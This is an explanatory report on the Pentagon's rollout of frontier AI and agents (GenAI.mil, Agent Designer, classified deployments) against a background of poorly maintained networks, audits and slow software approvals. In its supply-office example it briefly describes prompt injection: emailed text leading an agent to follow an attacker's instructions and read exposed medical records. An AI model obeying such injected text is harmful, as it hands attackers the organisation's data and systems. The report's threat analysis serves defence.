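# Can Militaries Safely Adopt Frontier AI When Their Software Security Is Weak?

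## Frontier AI on military networks: background

Armed forces have begun to connect commercial AI models to the networks they use for office work, planning operations and choosing targets. The United States has published more about this than other countries. By the autumn of 2026, more than half the staff of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had used such models at work. But commanders and auditors say many military networks are poorly maintained, with unpatched software, old machines still in service and little monitoring of some parts.

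Whether militaries can adopt frontier AI safely depends largely on what "safely" means. On the strictest reading, adoption is safe only if it adds no serious risk. A weak network makes that hard, because an AI system inherits the flaws of whatever it connects to.

A looser reading requires that the AI carry no more risk than the systems already in use. A weak network makes this test easier to pass. If a base already runs a database that nobody has patched for years, an AI tool can be easy to exploit and still be no worse than the database. But the tool usually runs alongside the database instead of replacing it, so the base ends up with both risks.

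Another test of safety is to compare adopting AI with not adopting it. A military that waits may fall behind an adversary or leave flaws in place that AI could have found, so adopting a tool that adds some risk might still be safer. Pentagon policy leans this way. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he didn't estimate either. A system can pass this test but fail the strict one, so a claim that a deployment is safe means little without the standard used to judge it.

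### The basic terms, in one office

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok all run on frontier models. On its own, a frontier model takes in text or images and produces text, code or images. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools that let it read files, run code, send messages or change settings over many steps.

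Suppose a supply office on an air base has to report every Friday which spare parts are running short. The clerk reads emails from suppliers, looks up maintenance spreadsheets on a shared drive, and checks orders in a database on a fifteen-year-old server. The clerk could paste some of this material into a chat tool, correct the draft and send it. Alternatively, the clerk could give an AI agent access to the inbox, the drive and the ordering account, and ask it for the report. The agent would then open the emails, search the drive, query the database, write the report and perhaps order whatever is short.

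An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out or gain control. Before the office adopted AI, its attack surface already included the inbox, the server and every password. The agent enlarges it. Anyone who can email the office can now send text to a model that has access to the drive and the ordering account, and some text can make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The agent's login and the connection to the service that runs the model also become targets.

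Baseline security means how well a network is patched, configured, monitored and access-controlled before any AI is added. In the supply office, it determines how far the damage from a mistake can spread. Suppose someone gave the whole base read access to the shared drive years ago, and a folder of medical records has sat there unnoticed since. The clerk would probably never come across it. An agent searching the drive for shortages might read it in seconds, and an attacker who controls the agent would then have it too. If the server keeps no useful logs, nobody will find out afterwards what the attacker took. The AI makes both flaws easier to exploit, though it caused neither.

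### Networks and impact levels

Most American military office work runs on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet. The Pentagon keeps its classified networks, SIPRNet for secret information and JWICS for top secret, separate from the internet. Special access programs further limit access to people cleared for a particular project. Separation from the internet shuts out many attackers, but files, software updates and people still have to move between the networks.

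Much of what NIPRNet carries is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must protect even though it is not classified. Examples include personnel records and technical data about equipment. An adversary who collects enough CUI can learn a lot about which units are ready to fight.

The Pentagon uses a scale of impact levels (IL) for cloud services, where a supplier's data centre holds the data. IL2 covers material fit for public release, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI). IL5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes it as the highest authorization for data that is unclassified but not public. IL6 covers secret data. The Pentagon also mentions IL7 in announcements, which people in the field generally take to mean networks above secret.

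The Pentagon introduced AI agents on its unclassified networks first. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that it started there because most of the users are on those networks, and that classified and top-secret networks would follow. The unclassified networks are also the ones that outsiders can reach over the internet.

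### The strategy and its 30-day rule

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, GenAI.mil, is a web portal meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models, eventually at every classification level. Another, Enterprise Agents, is meant to work out how to build agents for office work quickly and securely. A third, Agent Network, concerns agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

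In the memorandum's most important rule for security, Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The text requires the ability to deploy that fast, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, read it as a requirement to adopt. They also report that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 mandated deployment on the same one-month schedule. On either reading, testers have a few weeks to try a new model on military systems before it goes live.

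Adoption has been slower in practice. In early February 2026, two months after GenAI.mil opened, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced that ChatGPT would join the portal, but staff could not use it until August 31. The delay suggests that 30 days is an aspiration for now. It doesn't show that the rule has failed, since adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model already in place. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the pace-setting projects' first demonstrations and, as of mid-August, had made no statement about their status.

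### GenAI.mil, from launch to September 2026

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. Before that, the Pentagon mostly used generative AI tools built in-house by organizations such as the Air Force's research laboratory. Those earlier tools had about 80,000 users in total, according to James Mazol, Michael's deputy (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The portal passed one million users in two months. The Pentagon reported 1.3 million users at the start of May, and the Department of War reported more than 1.6 million in late June. ChatGPT and Grok, both cleared for IL5, joined the portal on August 31, and Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users the next day.

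These are counts of people who have used the portal at least once, a distinction officials have not always kept. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). Mazol's September figures suggest a much smaller number, with about half a million people using the portal more or less daily out of 1.7 million who had tried it. Reaching half a million daily users within ten months is still very fast for a military.

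The highest figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that a senior official gave that weekly figure for the portal in late September. Only a day or so earlier, Mazol had put the all-time total at 1.7 million. His number may have been out of date, since it matches the one from August 31, and the arrival of ChatGPT could have brought in many new users. The two officials may also have counted different things, such as accounts and people. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "between 1.7 and 2 million."

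### A hundred thousand agents

In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents could carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared across a team. Staff built more than 103,000 of them in less than five weeks, an official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Popular agents drafted after-action reports or staff estimates, which set out what an operation would need. By May the Pentagon put the number of agents at "hundreds of thousands".

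This may have enlarged the attack surface less than the total of 103,000 agents would imply. Breaking Defense also reported about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages fewer than two sessions per agent per week, and since a popular agent can account for thousands, a large share of the agents must be idle most of the time.

Their reach seems limited too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official who complained in September that GenAI.mil had no API access (which lets other programs call a model), that it could not work inside an email inbox, and that "I can't build agents". The likeliest explanation for the apparent conflict with the 103,000 figure is that the official meant agents of the supply-office kind, which act inside other systems, whereas most of what staff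 have made in Agent Designer reads the files they give it and writes a draft. If so, the Pentagon has so far put many weak agents on its unclassified network and few strong ones. The same official spoke of "a vision to get there", but an agent with the inbox access this person wanted would expose the office to strangers' emails.

### Models on classified networks

Frontier models reached classified systems by a different route, inside products from defence contractors. The most important of these is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and direct operations. Kane and Chaudhry write that on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to produce and rank about 1,000 targets.

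On May 1, 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their products on IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. By Kane and Chaudhry's count, only one frontier supplier had previously been authorized at the highest classification. The announcement gave no deployment dates. In late September, Mazol still spoke of GenAI.mil offering frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks, and in special access programs, as a future step.

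Anthropic, the supplier on its way out, had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had issued designations under two separate laws. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic said it was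 considering further review. Michael said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models.

### A new name for the AI office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon changed the name of the office that runs GenAI.mil and oversees Maven from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to the Super Intelligence Office, as announced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the change marks no technical milestone. Less information about the office has been available since the change. Its new website lists only two officials, and in late November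 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

### Adoption elsewhere

There is less public evidence about other armed forces, and most of it is older. In April 2025, NATO announced that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, whose applications include large language models, for its operational command. That September, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions tied to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for military intelligence work. Their paper described a prototype, so it is unclear whether any Chinese unit has put it on a working network.

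## How secure military software is today

The officer responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks says they have been poorly maintained. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton leads the Pentagon's cyber defense command and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's shared computing. In September 2026 he told a security conference in Washington that the military had failed for three decades to treat its networks as weapon systems. "We have postponed and deferred the sustainment and maintenance of our systems," he said, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He added that cyber operators could no longer put off patches or operating system upgrades.

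Stanton also argued that AI has made this neglect more dangerous. Defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but an attacker with AI can chain together several flaws that look minor on their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described this technique in 2018, and AI mostly reduces the skill and time it takes. Stanton was also wary of using AI for defense. He said he wouldn't let people run an AI agent on his network unless they knew what it was doing, because a careless change of settings could cut off an infantryman's radio during a firefight.

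He is well placed to know, and the admission reflects poorly on his own organization. But he gave no count of unpatched machines, and a commander who wants more maintenance has some reason to make the situation sound bad. His claim can be checked against years of published tests and audits.

### Old, unpatched, badly configured or undocumented

People who call military software weak can mean several things. The software may be old. It may be unpatched, meaning that a fix exists but nobody has installed it. Its access settings may let people or programs reach things they don't need. It may also lack paperwork, such as a security plan or a formal approval. These faults often occur together, but a system can have any one of them alone.

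The air base's supply office keeps its ordering database on a fifteen-year-old server. The database's age is not a problem in itself if the manufacturer still issues fixes, the base installs them promptly, only the right clerks can log in, and the approval is up to date. It becomes a troublesome legacy system when the fixes stop coming or nobody on the base knows how to install them.

The laptops that the office next door bought last month have the right approvals and sensible access settings, but they are unpatched because they missed this week's web browser fix. The shared drive runs the latest software with full approval, but everyone on the base can read the medical records on it. The base might also have a modern, patched, tightly restricted scheduling tool for which nobody wrote the required security plan. The missing plan doesn't give an attacker a way in, but it may mean that nobody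 has checked the tool for the other faults.

The remedies differ as well. A campaign to install every patch would leave the medical records exactly as exposed as before.

Audits don't always make clear whether the faults they find are security weaknesses. In May 2023 the Pentagon abandoned MyTravel, its new system for booking official trips, and sent all users back to the older Defense Travel System, according to GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2026). GAO also told the Pentagon to show that the older system had met the legal requirements for initial approval and annual certification. The system's age and the doubts about its paperwork don't establish whether an outsider could break into it.

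### What testers found in weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) contains the best-known evidence of real break-ins. GAO relied on reports from military test teams that had attacked weapon systems between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with officials from the test organizations, the National Security Agency and nine major weapon programs. Nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could endanger its mission.

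The testers rarely needed advanced methods. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Several systems contained commercial or open-source software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. Another system gave users different levels of access, a standard safeguard, but did not encrypt its internal traffic, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password in that traffic and log in with it.

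Some program officials already knew about the flaws. One program had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of its system. Its officials said that they had identified a solution but that it wasn't in place because of a contractor's error.

Monitoring was poor too. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. On a third system, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

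Slow patching is partly a sensible precaution on weapons, because a bad update to a missile could kill someone. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can also take new software only when they return to particular locations. Until the patch is installed, the weapon stays in service with a known flaw.

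These tests are now roughly a decade old and covered systems still in development, so programs may have fixed many of the flaws before fielding. But GAO also concluded that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of systems built without adequate thought for cybersecurity, and that connecting a newer, safer system to one of them puts the newer one at risk. Weapons stay in service for decades, so much of that generation must still be in use. An AI tool that draws on data from these older systems would face the same risk.

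### Recent results

The latest test results look somewhat better. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major systems under realistic conditions and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged 6 of 12 systems survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable. Survivable roughly means able to carry out missions under attack. Over the previous nine years, DOT&E had judged only 40 of 132 systems survivable. Survivability covers physical and electronic attacks as well as cyberattacks, but DOT&E attributed the latest shortfalls mainly to cyber weaknesses.

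Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the underlying pass rate were still 30%, a batch of twelve would include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The mix of systems also changes from year to year. The rise is weak evidence of progress, and even if it's real, half of the systems were not survivable.

Testers also couldn't examine everything. DOT&E considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and the limitations it listed included networks or subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. It also had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command, which is responsible for cyber warfare, could continue its missions if the collection of systems it uses for its own operations came under cyberattack.

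GAO's most recent weapons review, the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), is mostly about how much security testing takes place. It covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs and draws on program documents, interviews and a questionnaire. Of the 19 fast-track prototype programs that GAO asked about cybersecurity assessments, 4 had completed or planned to complete the ones that official guidance recommended before the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before. Among the larger, traditional programs, fewer ran their assessments before key milestones than in the previous year.

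The Air Force is replacing the engines and radar on its B-52 bombers, and each program plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production starts. The guidance in force during GAO's review called for those tests during development, because late testing leaves less time and money to fix problems. Officials in the engine program told GAO that their overall plan balances risk against urgency and includes extensive laboratory testing before production.

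Most of the programs also lacked a strategy for zero trust, an approach in which a network verifies every request for access, even those from inside. Some had a reasonable explanation, such as not being connected to a network. A program may still control access well without a written strategy, so this gap is less worrying than a skipped test, which might have revealed real flaws.

### The networks that people work on

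Most of the public evidence is about weapons, but GenAI.mil runs on an office network. DOT&E's assessments of military commands are more relevant here, because in them red teams (testers authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) attack networks that are in use, sometimes during large exercises.

The results over the years are mixed. Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture* that red teams were finding the Pentagon's networks harder to breach in fiscal 2018, but DOT&E estimated that the defences weren't improving faster than the attackers. In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E wrote that years of its own assessments had supported the assumption behind zero trust, that adversaries have already breached the network. It added that even a partial version of zero trust, with experienced defenders, could help commands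 fight through an attack. A year later, DOT&E reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio had critically disrupted missions.

A red team needs only one way in, though, so its success against a network of ten thousand machines could mean that thousands of them are vulnerable or that only two are. These tests show that a determined attacker can probably get in, which is what matters most to someone deciding whether to connect an agent. They are much less useful for estimating how much of Stanton's deferred maintenance remains.

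In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an audit of five sites that held technical information about missile defence. At some of them, administrators had left known flaws unpatched, including one that dated from 1990. In November 2023 the same office published a special report that drew on five audits of contractors. These contractors store controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own networks, which hold some of the same data as the Pentagon's. The audits repeatedly found basic problems, including weak passwords and slow repair of known flaws.

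Reviews of business software tend to check documents. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) covered 24 business programs and found that two had no cybersecurity strategy and four had no plan for adopting zero trust by the 2027 deadline. GAO asked programs for documentation and followed up with officials when a program couldn't produce it. That method can't show whether the other 22 programs' strategies work, or whether the two programs without one are easy to hack.

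The military has made some progress in retiring old systems. The Navy acknowledged in 2020 that it had spent billions maintaining outdated financial systems. It has since shut down at least 11 of them and saved more than $100 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Address Gaps in Navy Financial System Migration*. Shutting down an old system is probably the most dependable way to improve security, because it removes undiscovered flaws as well as known ones.

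### What the Pentagon set out to fix

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists and executives that advised the defense secretary, published *Software Is Never Done*, a study of military software. The board argued that the Pentagon bought software as though it were hardware, fixing the specification and then waiting a long time for a finished product. It considered slow updates a danger in themselves, because users are stuck with a flaw until the next release. Its recommendations included a separate purchasing route for software, a dedicated type of funding and much more automated testing.

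The Pentagon took up several of these ideas, but its follow-through was slow and incomplete, according to *Compiling Advantage* by Ellen Lord, who was the Pentagon's chief buyer when the study came out, and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute. They report that a trial of the new funding type never grew beyond its original eight programs. They also criticize slow security approvals and warn that a narrow focus on compliance can create a false sense of security.

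One of their examples, a patch for a military accounting system called DEAMS, helps explain why patches are delayed. By law, money for developing new capabilities is separate from money for upkeep, so financial managers and lawyers had to work out which parts of the patch were upgrades and which were maintenance. The distinction didn't matter to the programmers, but sorting it out delayed the work, and better technicians wouldn't have prevented that delay.

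The Pentagon's current reform plan, the *Software Modernization Implementation Plan FY25–26*, reports that the Pentagon completed 27 of the 41 tasks in the previous two-year plan, carried over 12 and merged 2 into other tasks. But it completed none of the four tasks listed under modernizing the cloud for security and networking. It carried over two, which concerned defensive cyber operations, and marked the other two as overtaken by events. Many of the completed tasks involved awarding a contract or publishing a standard or strategy, which is easier than changing a working network.

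The new plan covers the two fiscal years that ended on September 30, 2026. Its commitments for legacy business systems were a playbook, a testing environment and the transformation of three systems. Three is a modest target for an organization of this size. Its security commitments were standards for writing secure code and a trial repository for "software bills of materials", which list the components inside each program. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, administrators can use these lists to see at once which programs contain it.

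There is still little evidence of results. The planners reported that the number of programs using the software purchasing route had been growing by about 50% a year, but GAO's July 2026 review found only three programs using it, up from none a year earlier. Both figures can be right because GAO reviews only the most expensive weapons, which have been the slowest to change. Among the weapon programs that reported using modern development methods, fewer than half used a software factory, a shared set of tools for building, testing and releasing code, though that share had risen since the previous year.

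### A new system with access problems

Replacing old software doesn't guarantee better security, as the Army found in 2025 with a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control. The system is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through one pool of data. The defence company Anduril led the team building it, with Palantir among its partners.

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer rated the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo, which Reuters and other outlets reported on the following month. According to the memo, any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or need to see them, and the Army couldn't properly track what users did. The prototype also ran third-party applications that hadn't been through an Army security assessment. One of them contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each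 had more than 200 flaws that still needed review.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the program. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and mitigating flaws.

These replies don't really conflict with the memo. An early prototype is the right place to find such problems, and the Army may well have fixed them quickly. Palantir's answer concerned its own platform, while the memo's main complaints were about the system as a whole. But the system's age can't explain the problems. The designers had started recently, with modern tools and well-funded contractors, and still produced a version that let every user see everything and would have given an AI agent the same access.

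### British government systems

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also using at least 228 legacy systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to cyberattack.

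The totals cover government departments as a group, so they don't show how secure the armed forces' own networks are. But they make it less likely that the Pentagon's problems have a cause unique to the American military. Large public bodies seem to find it easier to pay for a new system than to maintain or retire an old one.

### Are the findings too harsh?

One defense of the Pentagon's record is that auditors pick troubled programs. This is a fair objection to relying on a single leaked memo or on inspectors general, who tend to go where they expect problems, but it is less convincing against the larger reviews. DOT&E chooses systems mainly for their cost, military importance or interest to Congress, and GAO's annual review selects by cost and status. GAO did handpick the nine programs it interviewed in 2018, partly because they were heavily connected to other systems, but its main finding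 covered nearly all the major programs that had gone through operational testing. Big programs may still be less secure than average, since they have more software and more connections to get wrong.

In another objection, program officials told GAO that the test teams received more information and access than a real attacker would have. The test organizations and the National Security Agency answered that real attackers have far more time. A hostile state can spend months or years on a target, while one test team had 41 hours, so giving testers a head start makes up for some of the difference. The tests may even be too easy. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 *Cyber Assessments* warned of a widening gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of hostile states.

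AI also weakens this objection. One of the systems in GAO's 2018 review kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and people who could physically reach the equipment. Owners who trusted their staff might reasonably have accepted that risk. It is harder to accept once the system includes an AI agent, because an attacker who gains control of the agent starts from the inside, much as the testers did.

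The objection about secrecy is the hardest to answer. DOT&E put its cyber findings on the Navy's Triton surveillance drone and its new airborne jammer in classified reports, and GAO left out details that might identify a vulnerable weapon. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of flaws would help attackers, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the classified results are better or worse than the published ones and have little way of checking a claim that a particular flaw has been fixed.

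The public may also learn less about flaws in military software from now on. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) covered a GAO finding that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how broadly and deeply DOT&E can oversee weapon programs. The programs have also lost staff, including one that lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. If fewer flaws are reported over the next few years, it will be hard to know whether the software has improved or fewer people are looking.

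## How military software is approved for use

Before software can run on an American military network, a senior official has to accept the security risk and sign an authority to operate (ATO). The official can approve software that still has flaws if they judge that the mission justifies running it, so a badly maintained system may have a valid ATO.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) describes how the approval process works and why it takes so long. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, wrote the paper as a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She follows a hypothetical program manager who wants to supply the Air Force, Army and Navy with a commercial drone swarm that uses AI. She draws on public documents and people who work in the process, so the paper explains how approvals go wrong better than it shows how often they do.

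### From the law to the signature

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency and its chief information officer (CIO) responsible for protecting the agency's systems and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the step-by-step process agencies use to comply. The Pentagon's CIO delegates authority to the military services and commands, which assign authorizing officials to particular missions or technologies. Many of these officials are generals or civilians of similar rank. Outside companies can test a system for them, but only a government official can accept the risk.

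An ATO covers one system, with its users and procedures, for one mission. A new mission with different people needs its own ATO, though companies often assume that approval for one program lets them sell the same product to the next. Under the same rule, the approval of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil wouldn't by itself let the air base's supply office connect it to the ordering database.

The drone swarm needs several approvals from the start because each of the three services has its own authorizing officials. The swarm also uses raw intelligence, which usually carries extra restrictions to protect the people and methods that produced it. The Pentagon's CIO has no authority over that material, so the program needs another ATO from an official who answers to the intelligence agencies.

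### The drone swarm's path to approval

The manager works at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Before the RMF can start, the manager has to find an authorizing official, and no directory lists these officials. The right one might be the Air Force official for aircraft, the Army official for base security, someone at the Defense Information Systems Agency, or the Navy official for research. Some have long backlogs, and at least one real program from the same unit faced a queue of more than a year. After months of asking around, the manager finds an Air Force official with the authority and the time. People in the field call this search "authorizing official shopping", and it gives programs a reason to look for the official who asks the fewest questions.

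In the RMF's first step, prepare, each organization sets its own templates, methods and tolerance for risk. The manager has to learn those rules and spends weeks or months getting access to two separate portals. One official wants fixed templates uploaded by hand, while another wants a live connection to monitoring tools and sends assessors to read the code.

In the categorize step, the program rates how sensitive its data is, which determines the impact level. The contractor needs an unclassified copy of the swarm's software to develop and test updates, and that copy also requires an ATO. The copy could belong at IL4 or at the stricter and more expensive IL5, depending on whether it counts as a "national security system", and the guidance is unclear. Moving up a level halfway through would be very disruptive, so the manager chooses IL5 to be safe.

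Next, the program selects its controls, or security requirements. NIST's catalogue contains more than 1,000, covering areas such as encryption, passwords and staff training. NIST expects each organization to pick those that fit its mission, and the manager and the contractor narrow the list to several hundred. They ask the official to approve the swarm once it meets the most important of these, but the official insists on all of them, fearing that the program will stop improving its security after approval.

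To implement the controls, the contractor then installs tools such as scanners and firewalls, writes rules for who may use the system, and uploads evidence that each control is in place. Shared platforms can save much of this work, because an application designed for one that the government has already approved, such as the Air Force's Platform One, can inherit more than 80% of its controls from the platform. But drones in the field don't fit easily onto these platforms. The contractor could also generate some of the evidence automatically, but the manager doubts that the assessor would recognize it and submits static documents instead.

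In the assess step, an assessor has one to two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and check that the system matches its description. This assessor has never worked with AI, and translating between engineers and compliance staff stretches the assessment to a month. Carroll reports assessment methods ranging from authorization over the phone to physical audits.

In the authorize step, the package waits in the official's queue for months, then comes back because a document is missing. The manager resubmits it and eventually gets the ATO. An ATO can last up to three years, but this one lasts only one because the program has no guaranteed funding after that, and the official doubts that an unfunded program could keep its software secure.

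The last step, monitor, continues for as long as the swarm is in use. The program must track its controls and report any "significant" change, which may need another review, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. The drones soon need patches and new features, and the manager can either install them and hope that nobody objects or leave them in the queue for months.

The Army now also wants the drones. An Army official agrees to consider the Air Force's assessment, an arrangement called reciprocity. But the official struggles with its format and cares about different controls, and so declines to issue an ATO. The manager could take the dispute to the Pentagon's CIO, but units need the drones, so the program assembles a new package for the Army. The intelligence agencies have their own requirements, which differ from both services'.

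Carroll designed the case to show a problem at every step, so it is probably worse than a typical approval. A program would avoid many of these delays if its application were built for an approved platform and it sought approval from an official it had worked with before.

### How long approval takes

Carroll searched public and internal government sources and found no official benchmark for how long approval takes, either for the whole process or for any step. She cites an internal survey by a cybersecurity company that has done RMF assessments since 2016. Across 20 projects, timelines ran up to 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to portals. The survey is small and covers only one company's work, and organizations may be more likely to hire such a company when an approval looks difficult.

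Other estimates are shorter. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said an ATO could take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Kane and Chaudhry estimate twelve to eighteen months for a single authorization. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a timeline under six months.

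Some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. Program managers usually count from when the contract is awarded, contractors from when they receive clear requirements, and authorizing officials from when they receive a complete package. Suppose the swarm's contract begins in January, the contractor gets clear requirements in July, and the official receives a complete package the following April. If the official signs that July, the manager will report eighteen months, the contractor twelve, and the official three. All three figures would be correct, but halving the official's time would save the manager only six weeks.

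Practitioners told Carroll that programs seeking their first ATO lose a disproportionate share of the time early on, finding an official to grant it, getting access to portals and working out what the official wants. She presents her breakdown of the time as illustrative because no data exist to check it. If she's right, faster testing won't save new suppliers much time.

Even the shortest of these estimates is far longer than the 30-day deadline in Hegseth's rule for deploying new models. A supplier can meet that deadline only if an existing approval covers the new model or the model goes through a faster approval route than the drone swarm did.

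### Why approval is slow

Authorizing officials are scarce. One official with only a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and established programs with stable funding tend to get attention first. The problem also affects FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses cloud services for unclassified use. Agencies told GAO that they wanted new cloud services but wouldn't sponsor the approvals because of the cost, which included hiring extra staff.

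Programs also have trouble finding out what officials require. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, with different paperwork and procedures. Some keep their forms on portals that outsiders can't open, and staff have marked blank templates as controlled unclassified information (CUI). As a result, contracts are often vague. GAO found in 2021 that three of the five weapon programs it reviewed had awarded contracts without cybersecurity process requirements, relying instead on phrases such as "comply with the RMF". Contractors can't accurately price such vague requirements, so the program later has to change the contract and take money from other work.

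The people involved also have different incentives. The Pentagon separates security approval from buying so that a manager under pressure to deliver can't overrule the authorizing official, who is responsible for security. But the official may be blamed for a breach and faces no penalty for a delay, while the manager gets credit for delivering drones on time but not for preventing an attack. The drone operators are more likely to suffer from a slow or unreliable program than from a targeted cyberattack, so they may see security features as a nuisance. When a project is late, the manager can blame the official's queue, the official can blame the contractor's paperwork, and the contractor can blame changing requirements.

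Reciprocity should remove much of the repeated work, but officials can't search one another's repositories and sometimes don't know that a reusable assessment exists. If they find one, they need permission from the official who issued the original ATO, and then somebody has to work out by hand which parts still apply. Officials who reuse an assessment gain little from the effort and take on the risk.

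But officials can have good reasons to refuse. A drone swarm that guards an air base in Nevada faces different threats from one near a front line, where an enemy might capture a drone and study its software. The unit near the front line needs a new assessment of that danger, but it doesn't need the manager to prove again, in another template, that the same cloud service encrypts its data.

### How delay weakens security

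Slow approval doesn't reliably make software safer, because the flawed version stays in use while a patch waits for review. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because critical software fixes were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process." The officer was speaking on a podcast and, in the quoted remarks, didn't identify a strike or a fix. The account therefore can't establish that the delay caused the deaths, though it is a plausible example of the danger.

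Delay also makes assessments outdated. The drone swarm's documents described the software on the day the contractor wrote them, and months passed before the official read them. By then, researchers may have found a flaw in one of its components, or the contractor may have changed the configuration, in which case the official would be accepting the risk of a version that no longer existed. Assessments of shared cloud services become outdated too, because the manager has to copy them into the package by hand and the copies don't update automatically.

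The same delays can hold back better defences. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the lengthy ATO process made it harder for the company to offer more secure designs on its secret and top-secret clouds. Amazon has an interest in faster approval, but the problem is credible because attackers can keep working while a more secure design awaits approval.

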